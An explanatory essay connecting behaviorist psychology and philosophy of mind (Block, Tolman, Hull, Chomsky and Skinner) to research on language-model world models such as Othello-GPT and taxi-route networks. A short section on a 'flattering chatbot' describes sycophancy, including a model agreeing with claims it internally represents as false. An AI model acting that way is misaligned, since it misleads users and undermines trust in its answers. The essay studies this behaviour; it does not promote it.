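Watson and Skinner were telling psychologists how to do their research, while Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, was asking what sentences like "Paul has a toothache" mean. As a logical positivist, he held that the meaning of a statement lies in the observations that would verify it. Only Paul can observe his pain, so Hempel concluded that the sentence must be shorthand for things other people can check. His translation included Paul's weeping, his answer when someone asks what is wrong, the state of his tooth, and changes in his blood pressure and nervous system, so it covered more than behavior in the ordinary sense.

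On one reading, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle defended a version that stayed closer to behavior. He rejected the picture of the mind as a ghostly thing hidden in the body. When we call a glass brittle, we mean that it would break if something hit it, not that a hidden event is happening inside it. Similarly, "she is in pain" would mean that she tends to groan, protects her injured leg, and would take a painkiller if offered one.

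Such a translation tends to bring mental words back in, because she will take the pill only if she believes it is a painkiller and wants relief. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, considers a different objection the most telling. We normally say that someone acts jealously because he feels jealous. If his jealousy is just his tendency to act that way, it can't also cause that tendency, since nothing causes itself.

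The philosopher Hilary Putnam attacked the translation by imagining "super-Spartans", people who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out, though they will calmly admit that something hurts. He then imagined a community whose members won't even admit it. Block explains in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that these people have pain without any of the dispositions that are supposed to make it up, and that a perfect actor could have all those dispositions while feeling nothing. A logical behaviorist might answer that the super-Spartans would groan if they stopped caring about self-control. But caring about self-control is also a mental state, which the behaviorist then has to translate too.

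The super-Spartan example refutes a theory about the meaning of "pain". It does not refute Watson, who never said that pain is behavior, or Skinner, who could ask what kind of upbringing makes people hide their pain.

### A table of every conversation

Block, also a philosopher, noticed in 1981 that Putnam's argument works less well for intelligence. An actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how something unintelligent could perfectly fake intelligence. Block therefore designed a machine to do it. Programmers first list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two parties always replies sensibly. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random, and prints the next line. When the user replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine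 would have a sensible answer to anything the user typed, yet Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers who wrote them.

Critics have attacked both Block's reasoning and his verdict that the machine lacks intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts the verdict but argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, asks why the table should not be intelligent. If cognitive scientists ever produce a computer model of a human mind, an automatic procedure could work out in advance what the model would say in every conversation and store the results, so nobody would have to write the replies by hand. McDermott argues that we should then grant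 the table whatever mental states we would grant the model.

Even if McDermott is right about intelligence, the example shows that it is logically possible for two machines to behave the same way but work differently. One machine works out each reply as needed while the other looks it up, and no conversation within the time limit would reveal the difference.

The table would be too large to build, even for texts the length of a short paragraph. If a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of a hundred tokens. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of those texts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ texts. A table with a trillion entries could cover all 2.5 billion texts of two tokens, but not the 125 trillion texts of three.

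Block had made a similar calculation. He assumed 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a hundred sentences in an hour, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replied that the size of this number didn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a merely conceivable machine is enough to refute such a claim. If his opponents required an intelligent machine to avoid an explosion in the amount of searching, they would be setting a condition on its internal workings, and so accepting his main point.

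A real model that responds sensibly to a very wide range of new text, however, can't be doing it by pure lookup, because no physical machine could store a table that large. It must use some procedure that treats many different inputs alike. We can conclude this without seeing the weights, from the model's behavior and the limits of physical storage.

The conclusion is also quite weak. A test of 1,000 fixed questions needs a table of only 1,000 entries, so the argument applies only if the model can handle questions it has not seen. Even then, the argument doesn't rule out a mixture of memorized text and simple tricks. Block describes Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by searching for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might return a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Block suggested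 that a machine could combine tricks like these with a modest number of stored conversations and do about as well as most people, who get bored and lose track. Many other mechanisms use no table at all. Another of Block's imaginary machines predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body.

### When the test defines the trait

The physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927 that a scientific concept means no more than the operations scientists use to measure it. Strictly speaking, under this view, called operationalism, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals are two concepts. Operationalism appealed to psychologists who wanted to keep a word like "hunger" without making claims about the mind, because they could define hunger as the number of hours since the last meal. *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, a history of the early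 debates, finds that psychologists there mostly used Bridgman's ideas to justify what they were already doing and to attack rival schools' concepts. Skinner, for example, used them against "mentalistic" concepts.

A serious drawback of an operational definition is that its test can't be wrong. Block illustrates this with Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. If intelligence just means passing the test, it makes no sense to ask whether a machine that passed is really intelligent, or whether one that failed was intelligent but had some unrelated problem. Similarly, if hunger means pressing a lever for food, a starving rat that is too weak to press is not hungry.

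In 1948 the psychologists Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl distinguished two ways of using a word for something unobserved. One, the intervening variable, only summarizes relations between things that researchers can observe. Suppose experimenters can make a rat drink more by withholding water, adding salt to its food or heating its cage. They measure how much it drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water and how bitter a drink it will accept. Describing how each condition affects each measure takes nine relations. If the measures rise and fall together, the experimenters can instead describe how each condition affects "thirst" and how thirst affects each measure, which takes only six. As long as those six relations give the right predictions, the experimenters can't be wrong about thirst.

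A hypothetical construct is something that is assumed to exist. A physiologist might propose that all three conditions raise the concentration of the rat's body fluids and that this acts on its brain. The proposal could be false even if it predicted every measurement correctly, and researchers could test it by taking blood samples. *Methodological Behaviorism as a Radical Behaviorist Views It*, an article on operational definitions in psychology, describes a change that fits this distinction. At one stage, psychologists had to define a mental term completely by observable operations. Later, a partial definition was enough, which left room for the term to refer to something beyond those operations.

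Serapio-García's team gave language models two Big Five personality questionnaires and found that the results barely agreed for a large base model. A strict operationalist would say that the questionnaires measured different traits and that neither was mistaken. Someone who treats extraversion as an intervening variable would say that there was no common pattern to summarize. Someone who treats it as a hypothetical construct would ask whether the questionnaires had failed or the model had no such trait. The questionnaires agreed closely for a model with further training, which makes a summary score much more useful but doesn't show whether anything inside the model corresponds to it.

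### Three stances toward a flattering chatbot

Suppose a chatbot agrees with its users too readily. One team studies this using only prompts and answers. Another attributes it to the chatbot's training, in which raters scored agreeable answers higher. A third defines "sycophancy" as the chatbot's score on a particular test. All three teams could be called behaviorists, but they face different objections.

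If a probe later shows that the model's activations distinguish true claims from false ones even when the model agrees with both, the first team has missed something. The explanation from training could still be correct, since raters may have rewarded the model for agreeing with claims that it represented as false. If two models trained with the same rewards behave differently on a new kind of question, the explanation from training is incomplete, though finding this out requires a test of outputs. If a second sycophancy test ranks chatbots in a different order, the third team can no longer equate its score with sycophancy, though it can still use the score as evidence.

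The last stance is closer to Bridgman's operationalism than to the logical behaviorism of Hempel or Ryle. A logical behaviorist would define sycophancy by what the chatbot would do in every relevant situation, and could accept that a single test gives the wrong result. Putnam's argument would also apply to that broader definition.

| Behaviorist thesis | Stance in language model research | Main objection | What the objection leaves untouched |
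|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological behaviorism: only observable behavior counts as data | Test only the model's outputs | Different mechanisms can produce the same outputs | Explanations of those outputs by the rewards used in training |
| Radical behaviorism: the causes of behavior lie in the history of reinforcement | Explain the model's conduct by its reward history | The same rewards can fit different learned rules, which diverge on new inputs | Output tests, which can reveal the divergence |
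| Logical behaviorism and operationalism: a mental term means certain behavior, or the result of a certain measurement | Define a trait as a test score | A test can fail to measure the trait, and a system can act as if it had a trait that it lacks | The use of scores as fallible evidence, and the study of how training changes them |

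## What did rats learn without reward, and do language models form similar maps?

Skinner looked for the causes of an animal's behavior in the rewards it had received. Some of the best-known evidence against theories of this kind came from other behaviorists, who ran rats through mazes at the University of California, Berkeley. Their rats seemed to learn the route without reward, and to show what they had learned only when they had a reason to. Researchers now ask whether language models also learn more than they show. In particular, they ask whether a network trained only to predict sequences forms a world model, an internal representation of a domain's structure that it can use to predict or act.

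### Food on the eleventh day

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. The maze had six choice points, each with one alley that led onward and one dead end, and Blodgett counted an error when a rat entered a dead end. One group found food at the end of the maze from the first day, another from the third, and the last from the seventh. On days without food in the maze, Blodgett fed the rats later in their home cages. In the two groups that started without food, errors fell little until the rats first found food in the maze, and then dropped sharply. Blodgett called this latent learning.

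Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with fourteen choice points and added a group that never found food. In Macmillan's textbook graph of the results, *Latent Learning*, the never-fed rats improve only a little over 17 days, while the always-fed rats make steadily fewer errors. Another group did about as badly as the never-fed rats until it first found food on day 11. On day 12, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, these rats did as well as those that had found food every day.

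The rats reached the food only at the end of the run on day 11, so it could not help them before day 12. One reward had apparently helped as much as eleven. This is hard to reconcile with Edward Thorndike's law of effect, according to which a reward strengthens the responses that led to it. The rats had just made many wrong turns, so a single reward should have strengthened those along with the right ones. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout in the first ten days and that the food gave them a reason to use it. Psychologists now describe this as the difference between learning and performance. By day 10, the rats had learned much more than their performance showed.

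### The sunburst maze

The drop in errors does not show whether the rats had learned a chain of turns or the layout of the maze. In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish tried to find out which. They trained rats to cross a round table, leave by the only alley and follow its bends to food that lay ahead and to the right. Then they blocked the alley and offered 18 straight paths that fanned out from the table. The radio station WVAS (2013) explains the predictions on its website. A rat that had learned only which responses led to food should take path 9 or 10, the ones most like the old alley. A rat with a map should take a path like number 6, which pointed toward the food.

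WVAS adds that the rats did exactly this, but only 36% of them chose path 6. That is still far above the 6% or so expected by chance, and the next most common choice, path 1, drew 17%. A bigger problem is that a lamp hung near the food during both the training and the test, so a rat could have picked path 6 by heading for the light, without any map. Other psychologists who repeated the experiment, starting in 1947, did not get the same result.

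Tolman drew these and other experiments together in a 1948 paper, "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". He thought the brain was more like a map room than a telephone exchange, which connects each incoming signal to an outgoing one. The animal uses what it senses to build a "cognitive map" of places and routes, and the map determines what it does. Some maps cover only a narrow strip around the trained route. Broader ones help the animal find its way when that route is blocked or the starting point changes.

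Many later writers treat this paper as an early break with behaviorism, but *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that Tolman was continuing an old dispute among behaviorists. Tolman's earlier work fits Delmore's reading. He had called himself a behaviorist for decades, and he introduced the term "intervening variable" so that psychologists could talk about purposes and expectations while defining them in observable terms.

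### Hull's reply

Tolman's main opponent was Clark Hull of Yale, who wanted a mathematical theory of learning. In Hull's theory, animals learn habits, which are links between stimuli and responses that reward strengthens. The version he published in 1952 makes the tendency to respond, in simplified form, a product:

response tendency = habit strength × drive × incentive

Drive rises with hunger, and incentive rises with the size of the reward. Suppose that by day 10 a rat's habit of making the right turns has a strength of 0.8 and its drive is 1, but the incentive in a maze without food is only 0.1. Its response tendency is the product of the three, 0.08. If food raises the incentive to 1, the tendency jumps to 0.8, although the habit has not changed. Hull could therefore explain the sudden drop in errors without assuming that the rat had a map. But his equation now distinguished learning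 from performance, since habit strength represents what the rat has learned and response tendency represents what it does.

Hull also had to explain how the unfed rats acquired a habit at all. His followers replied that these rats did get small rewards, such as escape from the maze when the experimenter lifted them out, and that even the never-fed rats improved slightly. Their explanation may be right, but it is hard to test because almost anything can count as a small reward. To explain behavior that looks like foresight using only stimuli and responses, Hull proposed that a rat that has eaten at the end of a maze begins to chew and salivate in the alleys that lead there. The sensations from these small movements can then act as a stimulus for the next turn, which in effect gives the rat an expectation of food.

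Further experiments gave mixed results. Kenneth Spence, who was Hull's closest ally, and Ronald Lippitt let thirsty rats find water in one arm of a Y-shaped maze and food in the other. When the rats were later hungry but not thirsty, they kept going to the side where the water had been. Other experimenters found latent learning in similar mazes, often with rats that had been neither hungry nor thirsty while they explored.

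Psychologists also argued over whether rats learn places or turns. In a cross-shaped maze, a rat that starts in the south arm and finds food in the east arm has to turn right. If the experimenter then starts it from the north arm and it still goes east, it has learned a place. If it turns right instead, it ends up in the west arm and has learned a turn. Tolman's team found that rats learned places more easily, while others found the opposite. In 1957 Frank Restle argued that rats rely on places when the room has clear landmarks and on turns when it doesn't.

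Mark Packard and James McGaugh found both kinds of learning in the same rats in 1996. After eight days of training, most rats went to the place where they had found food. After sixteen days, most of them repeated the turn. But on the sixteenth day, when the researchers temporarily switched off part of the caudate nucleus, a brain region involved in habits, the rats went to the place again, so they still knew the place but had stopped using that knowledge.

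### Place cells and grid cells

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place. A researcher who records from enough of these place cells can work out where the rat is without looking at it. In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser described grid cells in a neighboring region. Each grid cell fires at many locations, which form a regular pattern of triangles across the floor. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared a Nobel Prize in 2014.

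These discoveries made Tolman's idea much more plausible, though we can't tell from them how the rats of 1930 or 1946 found their food. A place cell registers where the animal is, but its firing alone doesn't show that the animal uses that information to choose a direction. In 2020, neuroscientists in London found better evidence by using light to activate mice's place cells for a rewarded location. The mice began to lick for the reward even though they were somewhere else.

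### A board inside Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a map in a network trained only on lists of moves. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. The researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares, without the board or the rules, and learned to predict the next square.

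The network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. It could not have done this by memorizing games. The researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on games it had not seen.

They then used probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on a network with random weights, so the low error did not come from the probe alone.

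To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues changed its activations until the probe classified one square as a different color. Since one disc can affect which moves are legal, they compared the network's new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors (wrong moves included or legal moves left out), compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

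The linear probe's poor results depended on how the discs were labeled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe was then right 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for color. This is probably because the rules are the same for both players and the network has to predict moves for each in turn. The researchers could also change a disc's owner in the network's representation by adding a single vector at each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

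The board does not explain everything Othello-GPT does, however. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut. But changing the represented board at that stage still changed the network's predictions, so it evidently used both. Other networks also learn about the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama and Qwen, and report that all of them learned similar features of the board.

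Othello-GPT is nonetheless a poor example of latent learning, because it can't show that a system learns a map without reward. Its training corrected it after every move, and tracking the board improves the predictions that this training rewards, whereas the unfed rats got no such help. Othello-GPT is still evidence that training can produce an internal map even when it only makes correct predictions more likely, which neither Hull nor Tolman would have expected from stamping in responses.

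### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves well without having learned much about the domain. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a simplified version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

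They therefore proposed two tests that check routes further ahead. If two routes lead to the same street corner and have the same final destination, they should allow the same continuations. A network passes the compression test if it accepts the same ones after both routes. Routes to different corners should allow at least some different continuations, and the distinction test checks whether the network recognizes them.

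The researchers trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi directions from a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and the first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But on the compression test, where a perfect map would score 1, the networks scored only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50, respectively.

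Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fit the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, they got a much more accurate map, so random slips could not account for these flaws.

Then they introduced detours, replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones. With 10% random detours, the network trained on shortest routes produced valid routes for only 8% of trips, while the random-walk network did so for almost all of them. The random-walk network's success rate fell to 51% when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. They concluded that even this network was "very far" from recovering the true street map.

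Two years later Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same random-walk network and found an accurate map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to change the represented location. For example, if the taxi was one block south of its destination, so that the next move should be north, they changed its represented location to one block west of the destination and checked whether the network now chose east. In 200 such tests, the network chose the move that fitted the new location 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. This is close to what the London researchers did with the place cells of mice.

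The network had failed the earlier tests mainly because it lost track of its position on this map. It represents thousands of intersections as overlapping directions in its activations. The signal for the true intersection weakens on long trips when the destination is still far away, a situation that was rare in training, and a similar signal for another intersection can override it. The network then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every move, success on their version of the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Because these gains were only partial, the weak signal can't be the only reason for the failures.

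They also examined the networks trained on shortest routes, where the original conclusion holds up much better. The table combines the two teams' results.

| Training routes | Compression score (Vafa and colleagues) | Valid trips with 10% random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy (Beckmann and colleagues) | Street connections recovered by a probe (Beckmann and colleagues) |
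|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 8% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 0.05 | 3% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

All three networks did have what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a representation of the direction to the destination. When the researchers set it to a direction, the taxi tended to go that way. A rat with only such a compass would choose path 6 in the sunburst maze, and so would a rat that headed for the lamp. A compass is not enough in Manhattan, because the route also depends on which streets exist.

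Vafa and colleagues also applied the compression test to large language models. GPT-4 solved all of their seating puzzles when the clues fixed the answer. They then gave it different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and tested whether it would accept the same further clues in each case. It scored only 0.21. Given the taxi reanalysis, a low score like this shows that a model applies its knowledge inconsistently, but not whether the knowledge is missing.

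### Planets without gravity

A later study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025), tested whether a network that predicts the orbits of planets has learned Newton's laws. Johannes Kepler had described the orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun, and the same law applies to many other problems. The researchers trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet.

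A network that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples to predict forces. This network predicted them poorly, and the formula that best described its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the set of solar systems the researchers used. They conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. The network started training with no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501, and it never learned the layout of the intervals well. A network that can't locate the planet accurately can't work out its distance from the sun or the force on it.

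When Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added some noise in training to keep errors from building up, what the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. With only two positions, it was the other way round. Basic mechanics explains why. Over a short time step,

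next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, but one given only two has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to force.

The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately, so training on prediction did not favor Newton over Kepler. This fits a behaviorist's expectations better than Tolman's, since the networks learned what the task rewarded. The probes do not show whether the two-position network would use the force information it encodes in a new task, which the earlier study tested.

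### Knowledge that models can recite but not use

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, take their question from Tolman. They argue that rats can pick up information that is irrelevant to their current goal and use it later, and that neural networks mostly can't. One of their tests copies the maze experiments. They trained artificial agents to find 15 objects in each of a set of mazes. Each maze also contained five other objects, which the agents often passed but never had to go to. When the researchers made these objects the goal, the agents did much worse than with the 15 they had trained on. Some of their successes may have come from just wandering around.

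A test with secret codes shows the failure more clearly. The researchers trained networks on 4,096 codebooks, each translating 40 symbols into other symbols, and on messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain entries were never used in the messages. After training, the networks could recite these entries from memory, and could use them to encode a message if the codebook was in the prompt. But when they had to encode a message without the codebook in the prompt, their accuracy on those entries was close to zero.

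The network had therefore stored everything it needed. The same thing happened with facts it had learned in only one direction. In the researchers' example, a model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Who did Plato teach?" but may fail on "Who taught Aristotle?", although it has no difficulty when the sentence is in the prompt.

Damage to the hippocampus prevents latent learning in some animal experiments but not in others. This led Lampinen and colleagues to try giving the networks something like a memory for particular events by placing a relevant training document in the prompt, usually among irrelevant ones. With these documents, the networks solved the code and reversal tests almost completely. The agents in the mazes also improved, but still did much worse on the five neglected objects. The researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the networks did not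 have to find it, which may be the hardest part in practice. The networks also had to learn how to use such documents. When their training lacked examples that required using information from elsewhere in the same text, accuracy on the new reversals was only about 12%.

Networks do sometimes combine facts from separate documents. In one study that Lampinen and colleagues discuss, models learned from different texts that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. Asked to reply as Latent's AI, they sometimes answered in German. Success rates in such studies are usually low, and simple associations between the names may explain some of the successes. In Lampinen and colleagues' own tests, networks also did fairly well on reversed facts when similar things had similar properties, because they could guess from the associations.

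### A test closer to Tolman's

Reading the board from Othello-GPT's activations, or a taxi's location from the taxi network's, is like recording from place cells. Tolman couldn't do that, so he changed the rats' situation and inferred what they knew from what they did next. The tests using detours, the force task and the neglected objects are much closer to his method and have similar weaknesses. A rat could pass the sunburst test without a map by following a lamp, and the taxi network trained on random walks failed on detours despite having an accurate map.

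The 1930 experiment had an advantage over the sunburst maze, because one reward was clearly too little to teach fourteen turns. Researchers can make the same argument about a model by training it briefly on a new task and giving the same examples to a network without the earlier training. If the model needs ten examples and the other network needs ten thousand, the earlier training must have supplied most of what the task requires. If both need ten thousand, the model may lack the knowledge, or it may have it in a form that training on the new task can't make use of, as with the codebooks. Tolman would have had to design another maze to find out which. A researcher with the weights can look for the knowledge with a probe, change it, and see whether the model's answers change too.

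## What did Chomsky object to in Skinner's account of language, and did he succeed?

The behaviorists who argued about mazes expected their principles to apply to people too, and speech was the obvious test. Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, traces Skinner's book on language to a conversation in 1934. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead told Skinner that behaviorism might explain everything else people do, but not language. He challenged Skinner to account for the remark "No black scorpion is falling upon this table", which mentions something that is not there. Skinner began an outline that night and published the book 23 years later.

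### Asking for water

Skinner's model was a rat in a box with a bar. When the rat presses the bar, it gets a food pellet, and it then presses more often. Skinner called the food a reinforcer and the pressing an operant, meaning behavior that has no obvious trigger and becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences. If pellets come only while a light is on, the rat learns to press only then, and the light is a stimulus that controls the response.

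In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) proposed that people learn to speak in the same way, except that other people supply the reinforcement. The opening chapter, *A Functional Analysis of Verbal Behavior*, gives the example of a thirsty man, who can walk to a drinking fountain or ask for a glass of water. The sounds he makes have no effect on the water and work only because a listener has learned to respond to them.

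Skinner sorted utterances by their causes. A mand is a response that a particular consequence has reinforced in the past, so the speaker tends to produce it when deprived of that consequence or when trying to escape something unpleasant. A tact is a response that a particular object or event, or a property of one, makes more likely. When a thirsty child says "water" to get a drink, the word is a mand. When a child says "water" at the sight of a puddle, having earned approval for such remarks before, it is a tact. We therefore can't classify the word without knowing what led the child to say it.

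Other categories cover responses to earlier words, such as "Paris" after "the capital of France", and words that modify the speaker's other words, such as "I recall" or "not". Skinner put grammar in this last group. He also thought most remarks have several causes. The introduction to the 2020 edition of Skinner's book gives the example of a customer who orders coffee. The request is partly a mand, but the smell of coffee, the word on the menu and another customer's order may make it more likely.

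The book reports no experiments. Skinner had collected some on verbal behavior but left them out because he could not find experiments for most of his analysis. He compared his method to astronomy, where scientists use principles from the laboratory to interpret things they can't experiment on.

### What a painting makes people say

The linguist Noam Chomsky thought this method gave Skinner's account a scientific authority it had not earned. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) accepted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" had fairly clear meanings in experiments with bars and pellets. But he argued that if the words keep those meanings when applied to conversation, Skinner's claims are false or cover almost nothing that people say. If Skinner instead stretches the meanings to fit, Chomsky argued, his claims only restate, less precisely, what everyone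 already believes.

Skinner wrote that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to "extremely subtle properties" of the painting. Chomsky asked what Skinner would say if the viewer had instead said "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Tilted", "Hideous" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only reply that some other property of the painting had controlled the remark. Because there is always another property to name, no remark could prove the explanation wrong, and we can't use it to predict what the viewer will say. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote. In the rat experiment, by contrast, the experimenter can identify the stimulus beforehand, because the experimenter turns on the light before the rat presses the bar.

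Chomsky also objected to Skinner's account of proper names, which held that a particular person or thing controls the use of its name. Chomsky said that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever encountering the man or the city. He also pointed out that we are not generally more likely to say someone's full name when that person is in front of us.

Chomsky made the same kind of argument about reinforcement. Skinner defined a reinforcer as a stimulus that strengthens the behavior it follows, so reinforcers strengthen behavior by definition. This isn't a problem in the laboratory, where experimenters who know that pellets work on rats can test what happens when only every tenth lever press produces one. But in *Verbal Behavior*, a child reinforces himself by imitating the sounds of airplanes, a writer may be reinforced by readers who live centuries later, and a person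 can find it reinforcing to "hear" his own name when nobody has said it. Chomsky concluded that, used this way, "X is reinforced by Y" meant little more than "X likes Y" or "X wants Y".

Mands had a similar problem. If someone says "Pass the salt", we might say that they are deprived of salt, but our only evidence is that they asked for it. The deprivation behind "Let me fix it" is even harder to identify. Skinner explained a person's response to a threat by their history of escaping the threatened injury. Chomsky remarked that, taken literally, this implies that nobody would respond properly to "Your money or your life" without "a past history of being killed".

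### New sentences

Newspaper readers constantly come across sentences they have never seen before and understand them at once. A behaviorist could say that readers generalize from familiar sentences to similar ones. Chomsky objected that this names the ability without explaining it, unless the behaviorist can say what makes two sentences similar.

Strings of words can look alike but differ in grammar. Chomsky pointed out that "friendly young dogs seem harmless" is an English sentence and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although both have five words with the same endings in the same places. He also compared "struggling artists can be a nuisance" with "marking papers can be a nuisance", which look alike until we replace "can be" with a simpler verb: struggling artists *are* a nuisance, but marking papers *is* one. To choose the right verb, a speaker must be sensitive to a structural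 difference that is not visible in the original sentences.

Chomsky proposed that speakers have internalized a grammar, a system of rules that can generate sentences they have never heard, much as someone who knows the rules of addition can add two numbers they have never added before. He also suggested that children could not acquire such a grammar so quickly unless they were somehow specially designed to do it, which he and others later developed into the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. The point about new sentences doesn't depend on that claim, because even if children learn all of grammar from experience, we still need to know what they have learned that lets them handle a new sentence.

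### Six words that sound like "right"

To explain how people produce speech, Chomsky drew on a 1951 paper by the neurophysiologist Karl Lashley. Watson and other behaviorists had explained sequences of movements as reflex chains, in which the sensation from one movement triggers the next. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) summarizes Lashley's three main reasons for rejecting this. People and animals can carry out movements even without sensation from them. Some sequences are too fast for each movement to wait for a signal from the one before. And people's mistakes often show that they have already planned what comes later. For example, someone who says "our queer old dean" instead of "our dear old queen" has used the first sound of "queen" two words too early.

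Lashley also composed a sentence that begins "The mill-wright on my right thinks it right" and goes on to use "rite", "right" and "write". The speaker makes the same sound six times, and a different word follows each time. If the sound alone triggered the next word, the same word should follow every time. Lashley argued that a broader plan for the whole sentence must determine where each sound goes.

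Later studies of errors support this. When people accidentally exchange two words, they usually swap a noun for a noun or a verb for a verb. Rosenbaum and colleagues also describe a baseball announcer who meant to say "two outs and one run" but said "two out and one runs". The misplaced ending was pronounced "z", as is normal after "run", not "s" as in "outs". The announcer evidently planned the plural ending separately from its sound, and fitted the sound to "run".

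This is strong evidence against simple chains but weaker evidence against Skinner, who thought that a speaker's surroundings, listeners and earlier words could all influence the next word together. He also recognized patterns such as "X tickled Y", in which word order shows who did what. But he supposed that a speaker builds a sentence by starting with the main words, then arranging and qualifying them. To say "Sam rented a leaky boat", a speaker would start with "rent", "boat", "leak" and "Sam". Chomsky found this implausible. Skinner's account also describes unobserved steps inside the speaker, so on this point the two men disagreed about which internal process to propose.

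### The behaviorists reply

Chomsky sent Skinner a draft of the review, but Skinner disliked its tone and stopped reading. In a 1971 lecture that appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner said he had no doubt been "shirking a responsibility" by not replying, and was glad that Kenneth MacCorquodale had now done so. MacCorquodale was the psychologist who, with Meehl, had distinguished intervening variables from hypothetical constructs. The journal that had published Chomsky's review rejected MacCorquodale's reply, which came out in a behaviorist journal in 1970.

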